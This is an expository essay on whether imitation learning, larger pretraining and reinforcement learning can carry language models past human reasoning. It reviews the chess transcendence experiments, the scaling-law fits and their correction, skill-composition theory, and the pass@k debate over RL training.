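Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess, where ratings measure skill well. They used games from the free website Lichess, which recorded about a billion games between January and October 2023. They trained three networks, called ChessFormers, with about 50 million parameters each. The first learned only from players with ratings up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500, roughly the average. The networks received games as strings of characters such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

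At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of around 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. At temperature 1, as the theory predicts, they did not beat their sources. The 1500 model played only about as well as the players in its data. Zhang and Malach say they got the idea from Maia 1, an earlier program that had shown the effect by accident. It learned only from players rated 1100 to 1200 but consistently plays at about 1500.

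Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. In games by the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. We would expect this if weak players play passably for most of a game but each blunder at a different critical moment, because the majority's choice then avoids most of the blunders.

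To explain the failure at 1500, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with added noise, while a 1500-rated player is not a noisy version of a 2000-rated one. They found that players' moves varied less at each higher cap in positions that came up more than 100 times. This supports the explanation only weakly, because there were just three caps and positions that common come mostly from openings and endgames. Variety is also the wrong measure. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, points out that a crowd needs weakly correlated errors, not a wide spread of answers. Players could choose many different moves and still all overlook the same threat.

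Later results suggest that a network this small can get well beyond 1500 even without a board, so its size probably didn't hold back the ChessFormer trained on players up to 1500. In tests for *CHSM8* (2026), a paper on a newer chess model, the new model beat that ChessFormer by 163 wins to 7, with 30 draws, a gap of about 363 rating points. Chess-GPT, a network of the same size that also reads games as characters, lost to the new model by only about 166 points.

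Evidence from ordinary language is thinner. Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures improved the answers of several language models, with 163 million to 7 billion parameters, to questions about Wikipedia passages. This shows that removing noise helps, but they did not compare the models with the people who wrote the training text. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2023), Aher, Arriaga and Kalai used language models to simulate a crowd of people making guesses. With some models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, the simulated people were more accurate than real ones, which they call a "hyper-accuracy distortion". Low temperature is also not always best, since *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning often do better on mathematics problems at higher temperatures.

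### Choosing the right expert and combining several

Voting is only one way for a model to draw on many people's work. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) used a formal model to derive five mechanisms by which an imitator can beat humans, the first of which was noise. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three mechanisms: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. They tested all three in an invented world of about 25,000 people, places and things with fictional names, linked by 54,500 facts. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote short paragraphs about this world. A language model trained on the paragraphs then had to complete statements of fact. Because the world was fictional, the model couldn't know the answers from its earlier training.

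Skill denoising is the vote described above. In one test, each expert had correct beliefs about only 20% of the facts and random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero, but stayed close to the experts' level at temperature 1. On a typical question, about 20 experts agreed on the truth, while the other 80 gave many different wrong answers.

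Skill selection works when people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's, so that each scores 60% on a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions. If both write equally often about everything, their mixture also scores 60%. If the lawyer writes 90% of the legal text and the doctor 90% of the medical text, the mixture scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 84%, in both fields. A low temperature isn't necessary. For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that transcendence of this kind requires

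E[(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)) × (*g*(*a*) − *g*(*b*))] > 0

Here *r* is an expert's average reward on a question, *g* is the expert's share of the text on that question, and E is the average over test questions. In other words, experts who do better on a question must also tend to write more about it.

In the experiment, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 topics and let each expert know only 1% or 10% of all facts. With enough experts, the model reached near-perfect accuracy, and it did better the more the experts kept to their own topics. The false beliefs appear to have been random in this test too, so part of the success may still have come from outvoting them.

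Skill generalization covers questions that no expert can answer alone. In the fictional world, one expert might know that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another that Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss, but nobody has written down who governs the place where Glimmerhold died. A model with a billion parameters learned the single facts almost perfectly and was also trained on 80,000 examples in which one expert had joined two facts. It answered 34% of the questions that required facts from two different experts. Always guessing the name of the right type (such as a person or a country) that appears most often with the second relation would score about 20%. Rewording the training paragraphs in several ways raised the model's score to 37%. It scored over 60% when it could first write down the linking fact, which in this example is the place of death. Abreu and colleagues point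 out that this turns the task back into selection, because each step then requires only a fact that some expert knows.

They also explain why a model might learn to combine facts. It could memorise every combined answer it sees, or store the single facts and learn one general way of joining them. If training favours the simpler solution, the model should learn to join facts once the combined examples outnumber the single facts by a fixed margin, which reflects the added complexity of learning to join. The experiment had 80,000 combined examples and only about 54,500 facts, so the condition held unless that margin is large. The model still failed on about two thirds of the questions, so training evidently doesn't favour the simpler solution as strongly as the researchers assume. In preliminary tests, using a larger model helped little. Joining two recorded facts is also modest compared with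 making a scientific discovery, and the researchers say their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery".

### Mistakes that most people share

If most people make the same mistake, a majority vote lowers accuracy. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. If 60% of the training text says 10 cents and 40% says 5, a model is right 40% of the time at temperature 1 and never right at temperature 0.

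Selecting the right expert fixes this if people who understand the problem write most of the text about it. It doesn't help when the specialists are wrong. In 1600 nearly all astronomers believed that the planets moved in circles or combinations of circles, so taking a vote among them or deferring to the most knowledgeable would have given the same wrong answer. A commenter on the post about Galton's ox therefore thought that averaging shows only that superhuman reasoning might be possible. Averaging helps to the extent that noise limits people's reasoning, but bias could be the main limit.

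A vote also discards good answers that few people give. The post treats any difference between the word a writer chose and the most likely word as noise. One commenter asked for an argument for this, and someone else suggested that the difference might sometimes be creativity. If one player in 20 finds a brilliant chess move, the model gives that move a probability of 5%, and at temperature zero it never plays the move if another is more popular. The post's author conceded that low noise isn't always desirable and recalled a venture capital firm that refused to invest in a company if all the firm's partners were in favour.

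Research on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's answers, suggests that a model can discard some errors even when it has a single teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes how Burns and colleagues first found this effect in 2023, when a GPT-4-level model trained only on a GPT-2-level model's answers closed a substantial part of the performance gap between them. The stronger model already had abilities that its teacher lacked, and the flawed answers were enough to bring some of them out, so the result is only weak evidence that imitation can create abilities that neither model had.

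Theorists have since studied when the student drops its teacher's errors. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) finds the effect even in a very simple network, where the student has more neurons than the teacher and stops training early. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) finds that in small image-processing networks with plenty of data, the student corrects the teacher's labels early on, but too much training can make it worse again. This may be because the student eventually learns the mistakes too. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) concludes that making the student's predictions more decisive can help it surpass the teacher, much as a low temperature does in chess.

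### Average players and the best ones

The two chess models that beat everyone they learned from had learned only from below-average players. Weak players often make blunders that most of their peers would recognise, so a model that plays the most expected move does better than any of them. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*, compares this to averaging the guesses of the ox's weight. He sees the result as support for the view that AI is a "cultural technology", Alison Gopnik's phrase. On this view, a language model is a means of organising what people know rather than an individual intelligence. Farrell considers the study a first step toward models that combine people's perspectives in more complex ways.

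This is a good account of what happened in the chess experiment, and Zhang and colleagues largely agree. They write that their result is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert, or that low temperature leads to new abstract reasoning. Farrell goes further and reads them as concluding that the result is evidence against AGI. But an experiment designed to detect the removal of noise can't show that models do nothing else. He also says that the effect fails for "really good chess players", but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, since they never trained a model on players rated above 1500.

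Strong players make careless mistakes too, so a model trained on grandmaster games could presumably play somewhat better than they do by avoiding those mistakes. The gain should shrink as the questions get harder, because the best people in a field tend to have read the same books and to get stuck on the same problems. People can also correct careless mistakes themselves if they have time to check their work. A model that avoids them might beat any grandmaster in a fast game, but this wouldn't be superhuman reasoning if the grandmaster could play as well with more time.

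## How far could larger pretraining runs alone take reasoning?

Larger pretraining runs will very probably keep lowering a model's loss, and researchers can predict roughly by how much, but they have no similar formula for predicting gains in reasoning. Anyone who expects scale alone to produce superhuman reasoning has to argue that a model must learn to reason better to keep improving its predictions, and that there is enough text to learn from.

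### The origins of the scaling hypothesis

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that the most effective methods in the long run are general ones that exploit more computing power. Chess researchers had wanted programs that understood chess as people do, but a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained human knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton argued that building in such knowledge helps at first, but that progress then levels off.

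Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" only partly supports scaling language models. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computing power grows, and pretraining uses only learning. He also wanted machines that can discover things as people can, not machines "which contain what we have discovered", and a model pretrained on human text contains much of what people have discovered.

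Ten months later, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured how scale affects the loss. The researchers trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law, so multiplying the compute by a given factor always lowers the loss by the same percentage. If developers divide the compute *C* well between a larger network and more training, the loss is proportional to *C*^−0.05. Ten times the compute then cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times the compute. The network's shape hardly mattered; a network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48.

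OpenAI then trained GPT-3, which has 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2. GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next token, yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. In the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern took this as evidence for a "strong scaling hypothesis". This hypothesis holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. Gwern contrasted this with a "weak" hypothesis, attributed to DeepMind, that researchers must still find the right algorithm for each part of intelligence before they can scale it.

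Gwern argued that a model would have to reason to predict text as well as people do. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits to predict each character. During training, it gets down to about 5 bits by learning how common each letter is, and to 3 or 4 by learning spelling and punctuation. At around 2 bits, its sentences start to make sense. After that, the mistakes readers find most glaring barely affect the average. For example, guessing at random whether Janelle is "he" or "she" adds less than 0.02 bits per character compared with always getting it right. Gwern put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and thought the remaining gap between models and people consisted of failures to understand, such as predicting that ice cream will melt in a freezer.

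The token-guessing games described earlier weaken this argument. Even small models beat the human players, partly by remembering names, though they certainly didn't reason better. Gwern had similar worries that a model might go on absorbing facts "without ever ascending to the higher planes of cognition", or that there might not be enough text for logical reasoning to stand out from the noise. GPT-3's success largely settled these doubts for Gwern, who still answers "I don't know" to the question of what an even larger model would learn.

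In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish a weak scaling hypothesis, that errors fall as a power law, from a strong one, that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as errors fall. They argue that researchers could refute the weak version but not the strong one, because the strong one doesn't predict exactly which abilities will appear or when. If they are right, GPT-3's new abilities were a welcome surprise for believers in scale, but not a test that the strong hypothesis could have failed.

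### What the formula predicts

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters. They fitted the final loss *L* with the formula

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens.

- *E* is the loss of a perfect predictor. It reflects the unpredictability of the text itself, and no amount of scale reduces it.
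- *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss that comes from the network's limited size.
- *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text.

Their fit gave *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, with loss measured in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

Their best-known model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Ten times as many parameters would divide the size term by 10^0.34, or about 2.2, lowering it from 0.08 to 0.04. *E* and the data term would stay the same, so the loss would fall by only about 2%. With ten times as much text as well, the loss would be about 1.81. Compute grows with *N* × *D*, so this 6% improvement would take a hundred times as much compute.

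The loss would fall by only six percent because most of it is *E*, which even a perfect predictor would incur. The part above *E* would fall from 0.25 to 0.12, so the hundredfold increase would remove about half of the loss that the model could still eliminate. The next hundredfold increase would remove about half of the remainder. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, describes such formulas as local empirical models rather than universal theorems, and is one of several works to stress that the slope can differ between experiments.

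Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, is already larger than the models used to fit the formula, so applying the formula to a model with trillions of parameters is a long extrapolation.

The formula also changed how developers divide their compute between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised making a model 5.5 times larger for every tenfold increase in compute, with only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and text should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its text, and did better on most tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss with a fixed amount of training compute.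 A small model takes less compute to run, so developers often train one on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

The published numbers were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data for 240 of the training runs from the colours of the dots in a chart and fitted the formula again. They noticed that the original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20, and that margins of error as narrow as those reported would have needed some 600,000 training runs. One of Chinchilla's lead researchers confirmed that the fitting software had stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the errors worse.

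The new fit brings the recommended ratio back to about 20, so the practical advice does not change. It also raises *E* to 1.82. By this estimate, further scaling could reduce the loss of a model like Chinchilla by about 0.16 nats, roughly a third less than the 0.25 estimated before.

### From lower loss to better reasoning

Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would mean better performance on tasks people care about. They compared the loss to the size of an economy, whose smooth growth doesn't show which technologies are behind it.

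Comparing Chinchilla with Gopher offers some evidence, since both used the same compute but Chinchilla predicted text better. On MMLU, a large set of four-choice exam questions, Chinchilla's score in international law rose from Gopher's 78% to 91%, in college physics from 34% to 46%, and in elementary mathematics from 34% to 42%. But in college mathematics it fell from 37% to 32%, and in formal logic from 36% to 33%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Differences of a few points on one subject may be chance, and both models are long outdated. Still, better prediction didn't improve every kind of reasoning at that scale.

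*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) tried to connect loss to ability mathematically. It starts with an example in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. A human reader is certain that "they" means the councilmen. A model that gives each group a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit when asked who feared violence, and all of it is excess loss, the part above *E*. Ambiguous pronouns are common, so a model that can't resolve them will keep making bad predictions in the surrounding text. As scaling reduces the excess loss, it must also make such misunderstandings rarer.

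In Arora and Goyal's theory, an unknown process picks a few skills at random and produces a passage that a reader can understand only by using all of them. A model's competence at a skill, or at a combination of skills, is the share of simple multiple-choice questions it answers correctly about passages that require that skill or combination. Arora and Goyal assume that the model's loss on these questions closely tracks its excess loss on ordinary text. They use random graph theory to show that competence at combinations improves almost as fast as competence at single skills. A tenfold scale-up roughly doubles the number of skills a model can combine.

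A simplified calculation shows where the doubling in the number of skills comes from. Arora and Goyal estimate that using ten times the parameters and ten times the text cuts the excess loss about in half. Suppose a model misapplies each skill 4% of the time, independently of the others. It then fails about 7.8% of tasks that need two skills. If scaling cuts the error rate to 2%, the model fails about the same share of tasks that need four.

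Some of these combinations must be new to the model. There are more than 400 trillion ways to choose four skills from 10,000 basic ones, while Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. A model that is competent at even a tenth of these combinations cannot have learned each one from an example. If the theory is right, pretraining can produce abilities that no single training passage demonstrates.

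This is the best theoretical reason to expect superhuman reasoning from pretraining, but it has limits. Each doubling of the number of skills a model can combine takes ten times the parameters and text, and therefore a hundred times the compute, so going from 5 skills to 40 would take a million times as much compute. The model also combines only skills that were already in its training text. It might find a proof that needs forty standard techniques at once, even if no mathematician could, but the theory gives no reason to expect a proof that needs a technique nobody has thought of. Finally, the theory measures misunderstanding by questions that a human could answer with certainty, so a model with no excess loss would understand human writing as well as people do, but not necessarily better.

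*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) describes a rival to this theory, the "quanta hypothesis", which treats skills as separate units that range from common to rare in text. Under this hypothesis, a larger model might mostly gain rarer skills, which would widen its range without making it much better at combining what it knows.

### Testing whether models combine skills

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) based their *Skill-Mix* test on Arora and Goyal's idea. They randomly picked one of 100 topics and a few skills from a list of 101, such as metaphor and self-serving bias, then asked a model to write a few sentences on the topic using every skill. Given duelling as the topic and four skills to use, GPT-4 wrote a boast by a duellist whom only an uneven battlefield could beat. The researchers took more than seven minutes on average to complete a task with four skills.

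With five skills there are about 8 billion possible tasks, so a model is unlikely to have seen a given one before. Most models struggled with just three skills, but GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. Yu and colleagues estimate that at least a third of GPT-4's correct five-skill answers combined skills and topic in a way that did not appear in its training text. GPT-4 was also one of the two graders, although people spot-checked the results.

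Larger models generally combined more skills, as the theory predicts, but Falcon-180B-Chat did worse than LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, which is less than half as large. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) shows that suitable training can partly replace size. After extra training on examples of combined skills, two models with 13 billion and 7 billion parameters earned full marks on more than 15% of five-skill tasks that used skills from that training. On tasks that used skills held back from the training, both scored below 11%, the level that the researchers regard as a sign of truly new combinations.

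*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) finds that a model with the necessary skills must also recognise that a task combines them and match each skill to the right step. This is the harder part of most research problems, which don't come with a list of the skills they require. *Skill-Mix* supplies that list, and writing a clever sentence about duelling is much easier than producing a result that experts couldn't reach. The test is good evidence that models do more than copy, but only weak evidence about how far they could surpass people.

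### The supply of human text

The best model size and the best amount of training text grow in equal proportion, so a hundred times the compute requires ten times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 1 trillion parameters should train on about 27 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters on 292 trillion, almost 20 times as many as Llama 3 used. The amount of text people write doesn't grow tenfold each time developers can afford a hundred times the compute.

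Developers can reuse text, and Chinchilla's training included more than three passes through Wikipedia. But Hoffmann and colleagues regard their results as independent of the dataset only if the model sees the text no more than once, so their formula can't be used to predict the effect of heavy repetition. Enlarging only the network also has a limit. Under the corrected fit, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would still have about 0.03 nats of excess loss however many parameters it had. That is tiny, but if Gwern is right that the last fractions of a bit require the most understanding, eliminating it could require much of the reasoning that models still lack.

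Patel (2023), in *Will scaling work?*, puts the shortage more starkly, through a debate between two invented characters, Skeptic and Believer. Skeptic cites a rough estimate that a model would need 10^35 operations of training before it could write a scientific paper as well as a person can. At 20 tokens per parameter, that would take about 6 × 10^17 tokens, nearly 40,000 times Llama 3's training text. Skeptic puts the shortfall at a factor of 100,000, too large for modest efficiency gains to make up. The argument's weak point is the 10^35 estimate, which comes from extrapolating how long a text a model can write before a reader could tell it from a human's. Even Skeptic calls the curves behind it "handwavy".

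Believer replies that most web text is irrelevant junk, so better data could go much further, and that models might generate their own training material. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had told Patel that he didn't expect data to be a barrier, partly for this reason. Skeptic expected high-quality text to run out in 2024. Progress didn't stop then, but developers have increasingly relied on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which don't depend on a growing supply of human text. These methods may have gotten them around the shortage, but they go beyond larger pretraining runs.

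### Is scale enough?

The best argument for scale is its record. Patel's Believer points out that OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and that GPT-4 did many things critics had said neural networks would never do. GPT-4 was about a 100-fold scale-up from GPT-3, and Believer estimates that another 10,000-fold scale-up would cost less than 1% of the world's yearly output. Believer also sees a parallel in biology, since the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. Believer doubts that a hard limit, if there were one, would lie just between mediocre and advanced reasoning.

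One possible limit is that training text contains a great deal of mediocre reasoning, some advanced reasoning and none that is superhuman. A model improving from mediocre to advanced reasoning still has examples to learn from. Almost all scaling results so far come from the range where people had already supplied examples, so they are weaker evidence of what happens beyond it.

Even Patel's forecast relied on better algorithms and hardware as well as scaling. He gave a 70% probability that the three together would lead to AGI by 2040, and 30% to Skeptic being right about language models. He also thought models would come nowhere near the lowest possible loss unless they could learn from material they generated themselves.

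Several prominent researchers think the approach itself is at fault. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article in the online AI publication Transformer, quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." LeCun wants machines to learn how the world works from sights and sounds as well as words. His JEPA design predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every word or pixel. A robot using one version moved objects it had never seen before. His start-up, AMI Labs, hopes to extend this to planning in general, but so far such systems handle only fairly short, specific tasks. LeCun's criticism of language models is therefore stronger than his evidence for the alternative.

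Sutskever's objection is more about how models learn than about their architecture. In the same article he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and says that it is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". His concern, as he told Patel, is that models generalise much worse than people.

The usual evidence for this is how much experience machines need. The Transformer article compares a learner driver in Florida, who needs 50 hours of supervised practice, with Waymo's driving system, which has covered more than 200 million miles. Patel's Believer answers that people start with knowledge that evolution stored in their genes. Slow learning does not by itself limit how good a model can become, because a model that needs a thousand times as many examples as a person will still learn a skill if those examples exist. But it is a serious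 problem at the frontier of research, where a model would have to show superhuman reasoning and where a new idea may have one example or none.

The Transformer article reports little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. That is true if scaling includes more than pretraining, but progress since 2023 is a poor test of larger pretraining runs alone. Patel's Skeptic emphasized that GPT-4 solved only 1.7% of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks. Newer models do far better, so Skeptic was wrong if the claim was that language models could never do such work. But newer models have also had reinforcement learning on programming and more time to reason, so their success doesn't show that Believer was right about pretraining. To test that, someone would have to compare base models that differ only in scale, using problems whose solutions aren't in their training text.

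## What do reinforcement learning and longer thinking add?

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so nobody has to show it how to get them. In principle, a model trained this way can learn to do things no person has done.

The best-known precedent is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017. The original AlphaGo had learned from human games, but AlphaGo Zero was given only the rules and began by playing at random against itself. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations and usually found a better move than its network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network to pick such moves without searching and to predict the winner, which improved the next round of searches. After three days of training, the program won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

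Go suits this method unusually well because a computer can simulate the game perfectly, play millions of games quickly, and use fixed rules to decide who has won. Language is much harder to explore. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model has vastly more possible actions than a Go program. A Go player chooses among at most 361 points, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, often thousands of times in one answer. A network that began by writing random tokens would almost never produce a correct proof, so it would have almost no successes to learn from.

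Developers therefore start with a pretrained model, which has learned enough from human text to succeed sometimes. Yue and colleagues argue that pretraining both helps and limits the model. Most attempts that stray far from what it learned in pretraining are nonsense, so training discourages straying. Reinforcement learning can work without human solutions, but in language models it still starts from human text.

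### How developers train a reasoning model

The Chinese company DeepSeek described its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). An experimental version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started as a base model and went straight to reinforcement learning, without first imitating worked solutions. The researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what it could discover. Each training step had four parts:

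1. The model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each, with its reasoning first and the final answer after it.
2. A program scored the answers. It compared mathematical results with the known ones and ran computer code on test cases. Answers also earned a reward for following the required format.
3. The program compared each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. If attempt *i* earned reward *r*ᵢ, its "advantage" was *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).
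4. Training made attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within limits on how far one update could change the model.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and each correct answer earns 1 point. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A rare success counts for more. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is about +3.9. But if all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that, as a result, a model learns least from problems just beyond its ability.

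DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400 such steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Its accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average competitor's score. Its chains of thought grew steadily longer, even though it wasn't rewarded for length, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Its reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the finished DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added thousands of readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward made the model slightly worse at its tasks.

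### New ability or greater reliability?

Researchers disagree about whether this training creates new ability or only makes existing ability reliable. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes the second view, that training mostly concentrates probability on answers the model was already fairly likely to give, which many researchers call "sharpening".

They usually test for it with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

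pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a problem only 1% of the time will solve it at least once in 256 attempts with probability 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 roughly measures what the model can do at all.

Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose that before training, a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%, but its average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

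Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and questions about images, in models with up to 32 billion parameters. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on 2,000 competition problems. Pass@1 on those problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On 821 similar problems it had not trained on, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3% and pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%.

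Yue and colleagues also compared which problems the models could solve. Given many attempts at the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. On about 50 programming problems, another trained model solved one that its base model couldn't, but failed four that its base model could solve. They concluded that the base model sets an upper bound on what current reinforcement learning can achieve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did raise pass@*k* at every *k*, but it can't help the strongest model in the world, which has no stronger model to learn from.

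One reply is that pass@*k* gives credit for lucky guesses. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, note that every move in a properly simulated game of Go is valid, whereas a chain of thought can contain a false step and still end in the right answer. A sample solution that Yue and colleagues print as an example of correct reasoning has this fault. The base model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel out, so the final answer is right.

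Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as a success only if the reasoning was sound too. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning beat its base model at every *k* up to 1,024. Another language model judged the reasoning, but the researchers checked its reliability by hand. Guessing probably doesn't explain all the base model's successes, though. Yue and colleagues had inspected its solutions to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Reinforcement learning may also make sound reasoning more common without adding any arguments that the base model couldn't already produce.

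Another reply is that Yue and colleagues studied models whose reinforcement learning had stopped too early. ProRL, a 2025 study by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, reported that after prolonged reinforcement learning, a model could solve some problems that its base model failed even with many attempts.

### The evidence of 2026

Pass@256 can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training. The total fell because the model became unable to solve a larger number of other problems.

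Chen and colleagues attribute the drop in pass@256 to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate pass@256 is already almost 1. More practice on that problem can hardly raise it, but it makes the model's answers less varied. In one run, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Their scoring gives a wrong answer −1 rather than 0, so the model can learn to avoid what it tried even when every attempt fails.

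Cai and colleagues got past such failures with help from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, trained the model on worked solutions, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points under ordinary reinforcement learning. This shows that a model can learn to solve new problems from a few good examples, but someone has to supply those examples.

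The clearest evidence that reward alone can produce something new comes from an artificial puzzle. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small network from scratch on rules for replacing strings of letters, so they knew everything it had learned. They then had it reduce long strings to a single letter and rewarded it only when that letter was right. They made some problems too long to solve one rule at a time within the 256-token limit.

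With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained network solved 17.5% of the test problems and none at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts, although both levels were harder than anything it had practised. It had developed shortcuts, such as combining the rules that turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a" to turn "bae" directly into "a". Abdulsalam and colleagues compare this to mathematicians turning a long derivation into a reusable lemma.

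They found the same effect in Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logical circuits. After training, the model solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long to solve step by step, within 16 attempts. Before training, it rarely solved any of them, even in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used a shortcut that training had never required, and applied it correctly on 7 of 9 circuits. These shortcuts compress steps that the model already knew, which is far from finding an idea that no mathematician has had. The small network invented few shortcuts unless its pretraining had shown it the basic steps chained together.

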